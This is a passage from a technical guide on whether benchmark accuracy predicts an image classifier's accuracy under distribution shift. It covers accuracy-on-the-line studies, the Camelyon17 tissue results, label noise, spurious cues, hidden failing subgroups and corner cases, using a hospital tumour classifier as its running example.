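For the second hospital, the simplest check is to have another pathologist read the 48 slides counted as errors. If eight of their labels are mistaken and the classifier was right, its accuracy rises from 88% to 90%. But rereading only the errors can never lower the score, and some of the 352 answers counted as correct may match a wrong label. The pathologist should therefore also read a random sample of those 352 slides, without knowing which group each slide came from or what the classifier answered.

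## When benchmark accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data

Labelling 400 slides from the second hospital takes pathologists' time, and a third hospital would need its own slides. The team could skip this work if it could calculate accuracy at other hospitals from its benchmark accuracy at the original one. For several kinds of image, it is nearly possible to calculate accuracy on shifted data this way.

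### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. For each training set, they scored many models on one ID and one OOD test set and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many pairs of test sets, the points lay close to a straight line. The line ran below the diagonal where both accuracies are equal, so models lost accuracy under the shift, but by an amount that could be predicted from their ID accuracy.

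The line is much straighter after a change of scale called the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. A rise from 84.1% to 97.7% therefore counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 84.1%. The fitted line is

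Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

where a is the slope and b the intercept. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line explains. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2 are newer test sets whose makers closely followed the original collection methods.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
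|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

When Miller and colleagues changed a model's size, optimiser, training time or amount of training data, the model moved along the line but not off it. Even models trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 stayed on it.

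These results are the best argument that probes add little. Where such a line holds, the candidate with the best benchmark score is also the best under the shift, and the team can calculate how much accuracy that candidate will lose. Any money for improving the component should then go into raising its in-distribution accuracy.

But estimating a and b takes labelled data from the new setting, as Mahbub and Biswas (2026) point out in *STAMP*, although some methods use agreement between models instead of labels. The line therefore can't replace the first probe at the second hospital, but it might replace later ones.

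Lines for medical images also tend to be looser. Mahbub and Biswas compared the AUROC of 44 chest X-ray models on one American collection with their AUROC on four others. On the probit scale, the correlations for three of the collections were 0.796, 0.785 and 0.832. R² was therefore between 0.62 and 0.69, so about a third of the variation between models was unexplained. For the fourth collection, the correlation was only 0.450. That collection covers only pneumonia, while the ID score was an average over many conditions, so the two scores measured different tasks.

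### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the line. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. An input x has mean yμ and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ, which can be scaled to length 1, and answers according to the sign of θ·x. A case from class 1 has an average score of θ·μ with a spread of σ, so

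Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

Suppose that the shift multiplies the noise by γ and changes the mean from μ to αμ + βΔ. It then weakens the old signal by a factor α and adds a movement of size β in some new direction Δ. Substituting these values gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ)

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. Only the last term differs between them. It is tiny if Δ is a random direction in a high-dimensional space, because two unrelated directions there are almost perpendicular. In 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003. All classifiers then lie on nearly the same line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with an ID accuracy of 97% would have an OOD accuracy of about 91%.

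The formula also shows when the linear relationship could fail. If the shift happens to move inputs in a direction that some classifiers rely on and others don't, θ·Δ is no longer small and the classifiers no longer fall on one line. Pretraining on other data can have the same effect, since those data may contain information about Δ. The shape of the noise also matters. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was only 0.44 with noise of equal strength in all directions, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, so that it varied most where they did.

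The proof covers only linear classifiers and assumes the data form two clouds of normally distributed points, which photographs don't. It is still a useful guide to which shifts to worry about. A new scanner that adds faint, patternless differences is more like a random Δ than a new stain that changes the colours the classifier uses is.

### Effective robustness

Once a team has a line, it can ask whether a component does better or worse under shift than its ID accuracy would predict. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* introduced effective robustness for this purpose:

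effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted by the line

In the earlier comparison of two classifiers, component A scored 97% at the original hospital and 88% at the second, and component B scored 92% and 86%. Suppose the team's previous classifiers lie on a line with a = 0.9 and b = −0.4. For A, Φ⁻¹(0.97) is 1.88, the line gives 0.9 × 1.88 − 0.4 = 1.29, and Φ(1.29) is about 90.2%, so A's effective robustness is 88 − 90.2 = −2.2 points. The same calculation for B gives a predicted accuracy of 80.6%, so its effective robustness is 86 − 80.6 = +5.4 points. With 400 slides, A's shortfall could easily be due to chance, but B's surplus probably isn't.

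B's training method is worth studying because something in it seems to help at the second hospital, but A is still more accurate there. Effective robustness can rise even when a model becomes less accurate on shifted data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* includes a test on neighbouring video frames, in which networks trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points above the line. The attack-resistant versions of one standard network, ResNet-50, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary version. They were still above the line because they had lost so much ID accuracy that it predicted even lower OOD accuracy than they achieved. For this reason the paper also defines relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when developers apply a new method, and recommends methods that improve both effective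 and relative robustness.

Few of the 204 ImageNet models in that work were far above the line under natural shifts. Changing the architecture raised OOD accuracy about as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicted. Among the most accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on far more data, and even they were only slightly above the line. A network trained on images from 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above it, but one trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.23 points below it.

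CLIP, trained on images and captions from the web, is a larger exception, and lies well above the line for ImageNet-trained models on several natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing the size of a training set without changing its source leaves effective robustness the same. A team that retrains on twice as many slides from the original hospital can therefore expect the old line to hold. If it adds slides from elsewhere, or starts from a different pretrained network, it has to check the line again. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned ImageNet networks stayed on the ordinary line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife cameras.

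### Tissue from an unseen hospital

The line fails most clearly in a case much like that of the second hospital. Camelyon17 contains small images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals, and a model has to decide whether each image contains tumour. The OOD test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training images. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan their slides.

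Miller and colleagues trained a range of networks on this collection with many random seeds. Models with an ID accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the unseen hospital. The task has only two possible answers, so 50% is no better than guessing. A team choosing by benchmark score could have promoted a component that worked well at the unseen hospital or one that was useless there.

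Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so random seeds can't fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the spread. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it.

The scatter on Camelyon17 may partly come from how alike images from one slide or hospital are. As with the LiDAR frames earlier, thousands of images can amount to far fewer independent cases. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by building data from altered copies of a few photographs. This made OOD accuracy more variable, and the effect was much larger when they did it to the test set than to the training set. Some of the Camelyon17 scatter could therefore come from the test images, but nobody has shown how much.

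### Higher on the benchmark, lower elsewhere

On Camelyon17, models with better benchmark scores can even be less accurate at the unseen hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, started from ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different seeds. They froze all but each network's last layer and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, using ten seeds, which produced 1,000 models in ten groups.

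Within almost every group, the versions with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy were less accurate at the unseen hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained models with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Those models covered a wider range of ID accuracy and made the pattern obvious. In some groups, both accuracies rose together up to a point, after which accuracy at the unseen hospital fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

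A spurious cue explains this, as with the ink marks on the skin photographs. Teney and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear regression, adding such a cue as a feature reduces in-distribution error and increases out-of-distribution error if the cue's relation to the answer changes enough between the two settings.

Teney and colleagues also show how researchers can miss the pattern. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten groups together, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of models with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. Selecting models by ID score also hides the pattern, because it discards those with somewhat lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. They criticise Lynch and colleagues' work on dog breeds and backgrounds on these grounds. Its models all had ID accuracies of 98 to 99%, a range too narrow to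 show a correlation of either sign.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations of varying strength between ID and OOD performance on four of five other datasets. In two of these, the version of a model with the highest ID score during training was often not the best one OOD. Many teams stop training when the ID score peaks, and on such data they would often keep the wrong version.

Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. They suggest informally that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with small shifts producing a rising line, larger ones producing scatter or a falling line, and extreme ones making every model do badly. The trade-off on Camelyon17 can be avoided, since other researchers who built in more knowledge of the task have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments. Even so, a team can't assume before testing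 that its own shift is small.

### How mislabelled data can reverse the slope

Ordinary labelling mistakes can also make accuracy on shifted data fall as benchmark accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, demonstrate this with a linear classifier that receives 300 numbers for each case. One number, the signal, indicates the class, and the other 299 are nuisance features, which are random and unrelated to it. In the training data, 20% of the labels are flipped.

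A classifier can't use the signal to fit a flipped label, because the example looks like an ordinary member of the other class. To fit the label, it has to use accidental patterns in the nuisance features, so it gives many of them small weights.

Some made-up weights show why this does little harm on familiar data. Suppose the signal is 1 for one class and −1 for the other and has a weight of 1, while 100 nuisance features have weights of 0.1 or −0.1. In the experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, each nuisance feature varies around zero with a variance of 0.1. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total with a standard deviation of

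0.1 × √(100 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

A case with a signal of 1 therefore scores about 1, give or take 0.32, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

Suppose a shift moves every nuisance feature by 0.25 in the direction opposite to its weight. The contributions no longer cancel, and together they lower the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5, from about 1 to about −1.5, so the classifier gets the case wrong. Cases from the other class move further onto the correct side, so overall accuracy falls to about 50%. If only ten nuisance features had nonzero weights, the score would fall by 0.25 and nearly all answers would stay right.

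When 20% of the training labels are flipped, adding data raises in-distribution (ID) accuracy but lowers out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. ID accuracy rises because the classifier learns the signal better. OOD accuracy falls because the classifier also has more flipped labels to memorise (600 in 3,000 cases, compared with 60 in 300), which takes more nuisance features and larger weights. Without flipped labels, both accuracies rise with more data.

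This shift is unusually adversarial because Sanyal and colleagues calculated its direction from the trained classifier's weights, which makes θ·Δ large and negative in the formula for the line. When they turned the shift away from the worst direction, the correlation stayed negative up to an angle of about 45° and became more positive as the angle approached 90°. Scanner manufacturers don't choose settings to oppose a classifier's weights, so the simulation shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is likely.

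Their results on satellite images are more realistic, since the shift did not depend on the weights. They trained more than 400 networks on images in which the region of the world was a spurious cue to the correct label, and they corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when networks trained on noisy labels did not fit them all, for instance because training stopped early. With noisy labels but no regional cue, ID and OOD accuracy were almost uncorrelated.

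Few teams would accept labels as bad as these, but the results suggest a warning sign that is easy to check. If pathologists disagree about 5% of the training slides and the classifier matches 100% of the training labels, it has probably memorised some mistakes. The team then has less reason to expect higher benchmark accuracy to bring higher accuracy on shifted data.

### Corrupted images and new classes

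How well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy also depends on the kind of shift. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained several types of network on CIFAR-10 and looked for ID measurements that predict OOD accuracy. For corrupted versions of the same photographs, such as noisy or pixelated ones, ID test accuracy was the best predictor they tried, although they add that it doesn't always work.

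Benchmark accuracy was a poor predictor when the classes changed. Chou and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to recognise new classes from CIFAR-100. All the networks had training accuracies above 99% and in-distribution test accuracies between 88% and 95%, but they differed much more in how useful their features were for the new classes.

Geometric measurements did better. The feature values of each class's images form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues measured the cloud's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions it spreads in. They also measured a related quantity, utility, which falls when a network compresses the cloud without making the classes easier to separate. Low values of both were associated with poor accuracy on new classes. A network that has discarded details it didn't need for the old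 classes has less information for telling new ones apart.

They then tested the geometric rule on 20 public ImageNet architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy, so a developer would normally choose them. On nine new tasks, such as recognising flowers, cars and skin lesions, choosing by ImageNet accuracy gave the better set of weights only 37.22% of the time. The geometric rule gave the better set in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%).

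The two percentages cover different comparisons. The first matches 67 out of 180, which is every architecture on every task, but the geometric rule gave no result when the measurements were too close. On the 126 comparisons where it did give one, the published accuracies imply that ImageNet accuracy was right about a third of the time, so the rule's advantage holds when both are judged on the same comparisons. However, the rule was right in only five of 18 comparisons for the two largest vision transformers.

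These results apply to a team that wants to reuse its tumour classifier's features for a new set of diagnoses. They are weak evidence of how accurate the same classifier would be at making the same diagnoses in a second hospital. The corrupted photographs are a closer comparison for that case, and Camelyon17 is even closer.

### Lines that come from the choice of models

A high R² can also result from which models happen to be on the plot. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models on census data from California to predict whether working adults earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on four other states and Puerto Rico. They trained each of 934 model configurations once on the original table and once on each of four sets of text embeddings. Each set came from a different language model, which converted a written version of each row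 into a list of numbers.

On the embeddings, many models collapsed, giving the same answer for everyone. A collapsed model's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is correct, so all such models land on one point of the plot. In one combination of model type and embedding, 61.58% of the configurations collapsed on both California and Puerto Rico. These identical points pulled the fitted line towards them and raised R², although the working models did not fall along a line.

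A made-up case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 40 working models average 80% in California and 75% in Puerto Rico, with a standard deviation of two points in each place and no relation between the two scores. Another 60 models have collapsed, and all of them score 60% in California and 90% in Puerto Rico. On the ordinary accuracy scale, R² for all 100 models is about 0.96. The fitted line slopes downward, but R² alone doesn't show the direction.

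The collapsed models in Puerto Rico looked like some of the best because most people there earned less than $50,000. Mattioli and colleagues recommend checking confusion matrices, which count how often a model gives each answer for each true class, and the F1 score, which penalises a model that ignores one class. F1 only partly solved the problem, since it still produced some false correlations. They also found a genuine line for models trained on the table that did not hold for models trained on the embeddings. A change in how a component processes its input is therefore enough reason to refit the line.

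The way testers choose the probe can also distort a line. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* shows that this selection produces a sharp bend. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet do little better than chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level accuracy climbs steeply. A line fitted to older, weaker models would badly underestimate the accuracy of newer ones on ImageNet-A. Any probe that a team builds from its current component's mistakes is likely to produce the same bend.

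### Why equally accurate models can still differ

A nearly perfect line seems to conflict with the retraining experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, in which a network's ImageNet score gave no useful indication of its accuracy on corrupted images. Both can be true, because R² depends on how much the models differ in ID accuracy. Let s be the standard deviation of their ID scores on the probit scale, and r the standard deviation of their distances from the line. Then

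R² = a²s² / (a²s² + r²)

Suppose about two thirds of the team's earlier classifiers scored between 82% and 97% at the original hospital, which makes s about 0.5. If a is 0.9 and r is 0.05, R² is 0.99. The team then retrains its best classifier with new seeds, and the copies all score within a few tenths of a point of 97%, so s is about 0.015. The line and the scatter around it haven't changed, but R² falls to about 0.07. The copies' accuracy at the second hospital still ranges from roughly 88% to 92%, and the ID score barely helps identify the best one.

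A team can therefore use a line to predict that a 97% classifier will do better at the second hospital than an 85% one, but not to choose which of two 97% classifiers to promote. Candidates at a stage gate usually have similar benchmark accuracy, because developers have already dropped the weaker ones.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a similar result for worst-group accuracy when the mix of labels from each data source changes. Across five training runs that differed only in their seed, ID and OOD worst-group accuracy were not strongly correlated. Five runs are too few to measure a correlation well, but the result is what we would expect from the formula.

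On Camelyon17, models with the same ID score range from 50% to 95% accuracy on the shifted data, so r is too large for the line to help choose between any two reasonably good models.

### When an ID score can stand in for a probe

The exceptions suggest conditions that a team can check with models it already has, such as old versions of a component, copies saved partway through training and models from abandoned experiments. Models that perform poorly are useful too.

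| Condition | Check on earlier models |
|---|---|
| The benchmark and the probe test the same task | Compare the classes and the measure used on each |
| The new model shares its predecessors' data source, pretraining and input processing | Refit the line after any change to these |
| The line covers the new model's ID accuracy | See whether earlier models scored both above and below it |
| ID and OOD accuracy rise together during training | Score several saved copies from each training run |
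| No collapsed models produce the line | Inspect confusion matrices and remove such models |
| The scatter is small compared with the safety margin | Compare the range of predictions with the required accuracy |

The team runs all these models on the 400 labelled slides, which takes only computing time. It transforms both sets of accuracies, plots them and fits the line. Saved copies from one training run resemble each other, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten separately trained models. A good test is to fit the line without the most recent versions and check how well it predicts their accuracy, since the team will use it to predict the accuracy of later versions.

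Suppose 15 separately trained classifiers give the line used above, with a = 0.9, b = −0.4 and r = 0.05. For a new version with an ID accuracy of 97%, the predicted accuracy at the second hospital is 90.2%, with a 95% range of about 88% to 92% after allowing for scatter and the small number of classifiers. If the contract requires 85% there, the ID score is enough to show that the new version would very probably pass on these slides. If it requires 90%, which is inside the range, the team has to run the probe.

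That range is for accuracy on these 400 slides. If the slides happen to be easier than the hospital's usual ones, every classifier's score is too high, and so is the line. Adding more classifiers therefore doesn't reduce the uncertainty of about three points that comes from having only 400 slides.

A team that has the labelled slides to fit the line can usually run the new version on the same slides in a few minutes and measure its accuracy instead of predicting it. The line saves real effort only when each run of a probe takes a lot of time or labour, as when people have to grade every answer or a robot has to repeat a physical task. In those cases the team can use ID scores to follow routine weekly versions and keep the full probe for promotion. It can't use the same line for a third hospital, because a and b are specific to one shift, and ID accuracy may predict accuracy at the new hospital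 poorly, as it does on Camelyon17.

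## Failures that survive a passed suite

Suppose the tumour classifier passes every probe at the stage gate, including the one on the second hospital's slides, and each probe has enough cases to keep sampling error small. It can still fail at that hospital, at a third one, or once engineers connect it to other software. One cause is a probe that differs from the training data in many ways but still contains the faulty cue the classifier relies on.

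### Shifts that leave a shortcut in place

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many of the training images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. The model could still pass a test at a second hospital with new scanners, patients and image formats if the test included X-rays taken after treatment, because doctors there also insert chest tubes and the tube would still predict the answer. In use, it would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

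*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) states the main condition in words, which is that in the new data either the cue's correlation with the answer must reverse or its signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

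A small example shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows (y = 1) from camels (y = −1), which are equally common, and receives two numbers for each photograph. Shape has a mean of 1.5y and background has a mean of ky. Each also has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data k = 1, because cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. The best linear classifier for those data multiplies shape by 1.5 and background by 1, adds the results and answers "cow" if the sum is positive. Its accuracy on a probe is

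Φ((2.25 + k) / √3.25)

where Φ is the normal probability function from the previous section. A classifier that ignores the background always has an accuracy of Φ(1.5).

| Background in the probe | k | Classifier that uses the background | Classifier that uses only shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Unrelated to the animal | 0 | 89.4% | 93.3% |
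| Reversed | −1 | 75.6% | 93.3% |

The shortcut helps until k falls below about 0.45. Making the background half as informative is a real shift, but a team that used this probe to choose between the two classifiers would still pick the wrong one for a world where the background can reverse. Noisier backgrounds have the same effect as weaker ones. With k still at 1, the shape classifier comes out ahead only if the background noise has a standard deviation above about 1.56.

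The pass mark also matters. If the contract requires 85%, the classifier that uses the background passes on the first three rows and fails only when the background reverses.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with linear regression, predicting a number from one feature that caused it and several that were only correlated with it. The model that used every feature did better when the correlations stayed the same in the test data, but the model that used only the cause did better when they reversed. They add that a small shift may not be enough to remove a shortcut's advantage, as in the second row of the table.

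More test sources don't help if the cue correlates with the label in the same direction in all of them. ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard training methods had high accuracy on groups of digits where the correlation was "+90%" and "+80%", but poor accuracy where it was "−90%". Adding a "+70%" group still left a wide gap between the worst and the typical group, whereas adding a "−80%" group narrowed it considerably.

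Under these conditions, accuracy on the line should disappear when the shift makes the cue harmful, because the models that rely on the cue most then have the highest ID accuracy and the lowest OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore argue that a test set on which the two accuracies rise together does not meet the conditions and can't be used to judge whether a model relies on spurious cues. They found accuracy on the line in most of the leading OOD datasets they audited, and called those datasets misspecified for this purpose.

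The argument works in only one direction, because a missing line doesn't prove that a test set makes a cue harmful. Mislabelled data, collapsed models and a narrow choice of models can also disrupt the line. A dataset that is misspecified for detecting shortcuts may still be good for estimating accuracy. If pathologists at both hospitals mark suspected tumours in ink, a random sample of the second hospital's slides gives the right estimate of the classifier's accuracy there for as long as they keep doing so. Some non-causal cues are also worth using. Symptoms are effects of an illness, for example, but Machlanski and colleagues point out that a diagnosis that ignored them would lose important information.

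Stanford HAI reports a recommendation to prioritise benchmarks without accuracy on the line. For these reasons, it suits researchers who compare training methods better than it suits a team concerned with one hospital. The team needs a random sample to estimate accuracy and a separate probe that breaks each cue it suspects. For the lung model, that probe would be X-rays taken before treatment. For the tumour classifier, a technician could wipe the ink off some slides and scan them again. Salaudeen and colleagues also suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation from outside.

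A team can check an out-of-distribution (OOD) probe by training a classifier on data where a cue such as the ink gives away the answer, then confirming that the classifier fails the probe. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, use a related idea for question-answering models, comparing OOD results with specific failures that researchers had already documented. Neither check shows whether a probe would detect reliance on a cue that nobody suspects.

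### Subgroups behind a good average

A spurious cue may mislead a component on some of a probe's cases and help it on the rest, so the average score can hide the failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a search method for finding the cases where the cue does harm. For medical images, it needs no record of who the patients were or how the hospital took them.

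They start by training many different models on the same data and measuring each one's ID accuracy. They run every model on every OOD image and record which answers are right. They then look for a set of S images that minimises

corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selected images)

where the correlation is across models and both accuracies are on the probit scale. There are far too many possible sets to try them all. Instead, they give each image a weight between 0 and 1, add a penalty when the weights don't sum to S, and improve the weights step by step. They use 60% of the models to choose the images and 20% to tune the method, and report the correlation for the remaining 20%.

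The most striking results are for deciding whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models for this task on four X-ray collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The table gives the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the chosen images.

| Images chosen | Share of the OOD set | Chosen by OODSelect | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
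| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 |
| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A plot in the same paper gives −0.60 instead of −0.46 for 55,000 images. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the whole set but worse on a chosen 70% of it.

Only the chest X-rays had a subset of this kind that covered more than half of the OOD set. In the other datasets, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower covered about 47% of a set of online comments, 41% and 27% of the tissue images from two Camelyon17 hospitals, and 6% of a set of sketches.

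MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75% of the new data. This is possible, but the correlations don't show it, because with a correlation of −0.3, many models can have high in-distribution accuracy and still do well on the subset.

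A correlation also doesn't measure how many images the better models get wrong. Suppose that, as ID accuracy rises, accuracy on 5,000 images falls steadily from 60% to 40%, while every model gets 90% of another 45,000 images right. Accuracy on all 50,000 then falls only from 87% to 85%, but the correlation is close to −1, even though the whole decline comes from a tenth of the images. OODSelect looks for a set of a required size, so it can include many images that make little difference. The 70% figure is therefore an upper limit on how many X-rays in that subset better models handle worse, and the real number could be much smaller.

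Wrong labels are another possible explanation. If an abnormal X-ray is labelled "normal", a better model is more likely to recognise the abnormality and so be marked wrong. Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy data can reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out general difficulty, including label noise, by examining the images that models most often got wrong, and found correlations near zero. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays or fewer, the correlation was exactly 0.00, probably because every model got all of them wrong, so accuracy didn't vary. For the hardest 2,500 to 10,000, it was between −0.30 and −0.44. This control shows that OODSelect does more than pick hard images, but it doesn't rule out mislabelling as an explanation.

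There is some evidence that the subsets have a medical meaning. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the heart and central chest cavity. But 68% of images in the 55,000-image subset had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full set, a difference too small to explain most of the subset. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance, but that would happen whenever particular images are consistently troublesome, whatever the reason.

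There is fairly good evidence that these subsets predict failures in new models, though not for every kind. The negative correlations held for models that were not used to choose the images, and they persisted, at a different strength, when those models came from different network families. They did not hold for vision-language models that had not been trained on the task, for which the correlation on the chosen X-rays was 0.94.

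The evidence about new patients is weaker, because Salaudeen and colleagues used the same images to choose each subset and to measure the correlation on it. Unless someone can describe what the chosen images have in common, nobody can tell whether a new patient belongs with them. When Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models for a description, one suggestion for a subset of everyday photographs was "x-ray or radiographic", and they concluded that the method was not yet reliable.

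Even a small search can produce a misleading subset. In the earlier comparison of two classifiers on 400 slides, the old one was right and the new one wrong on six slides. The new classifier's accuracy on those six is 0%, but only because they were selected for its errors. The team should instead look for something the six share, such as a stain or a laboratory, and then test both classifiers on new slides of that kind. With 15 classifiers and 400 slides, the team can't run OODSelect at close to its original scale, but it can use a published subset of similar images to get ideas for groups to test.

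### One kind of reliability does not bring the others

A component that passes several probes can seem robust in general. A Stanford project tested this idea on more than 500 image classifiers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) funded the work and published a summary, and *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) gives the technical details.

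The classifiers performed three tasks: recognising animal species, detecting cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images. The researchers scored each one from 0 to 1 on five properties:

- accuracy on ID data
- robustness to distribution shift
- robustness to adversarial attack
- calibration
- OOD detection

Corso and colleagues compared classifiers that differed in training data, architecture and training method. Almost every change improved only one of the five scores, and the scores were mostly uncorrelated. For example, training on altered copies of the images made classifiers more robust to mild shifts but did not clearly improve their calibration or their ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. There were a few exceptions, which seemed to be specific to one dataset. They consider the overall result consistent with underspecification, since meeting one requirement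 does not ensure that a classifier meets the others.

Pre-training was the main exception. Classifiers fine-tuned from a pretrained network scored more than 10% higher on the average of the five properties than classifiers trained from scratch. CSET attributes most of the gain to better robustness and notes a small loss of in-distribution accuracy. Pre-training on images paired with text worked best. Corso and colleagues also found that more training data and combining several models raised the average.

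This is good evidence that a team has to measure each property it needs. It is only indirect evidence about whether a classifier that stays accurate with a new scanner will stay accurate with a new stain, because only one of the five scores measures accuracy under shift. D'Amour and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their experiments, networks that did well on pixelated photographs did not reliably do well on blurred ones. The CSET project doesn't contradict accuracy on the line, because a robustness score that measures how much accuracy a model loses can be unrelated to ID accuracy even when raw OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy closely.

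Averaging the five scores can again hide failures. A classifier with four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2 has the same average as one that scores 0.76 on all five. If the 0.2 is for OOD detection, the classifier may give a confident diagnosis for a type of tumour absent from its training data. CSET advises against a single test procedure for reliability and recommends deciding which properties matter for each use.

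### Corner cases and combinations

Some failures survive a passed suite because nobody thought to test for them, and others because they are too rare to affect the score. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, observe that a system with 99% accuracy can have severe faults in the remaining 1%. They object that ordinary tests give every input, context and type of error the same weight. For example, a stop-sign detector's score drops by the same amount whether it misses a sign on an empty road or one where pedestrians are crossing.

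Testing on data from the target setting doesn't remove this problem, because a case that is rare in use will be just as rare in a representative sample. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that developers write tests for particular corner cases and rank them by severity, as software engineers do. For the tumour classifier, a test might use a slide with two types of tumour, or a tumour that has almost entirely died after treatment.

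A component can also pass every probe and still fail when several ordinary conditions change together. *OOD-Chameleon* notes that real applications often involve several shifts at once, in combinations that are hard to analyse. If 20 conditions can each be normal or altered, there are 20 single shifts, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in all, and a suite with one probe per condition covers only the single shifts.

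A component can pass two probes that each test one shift, then fail when both shifts occur together. Suppose the classifier can recognise densely packed nuclei by either their colour or their sharp edges. It can rely on the edges when a heavier stain changes the colour, and on the colour when the scan is blurred. It fails on a slide that is both heavily stained and blurred because it can use neither cue.

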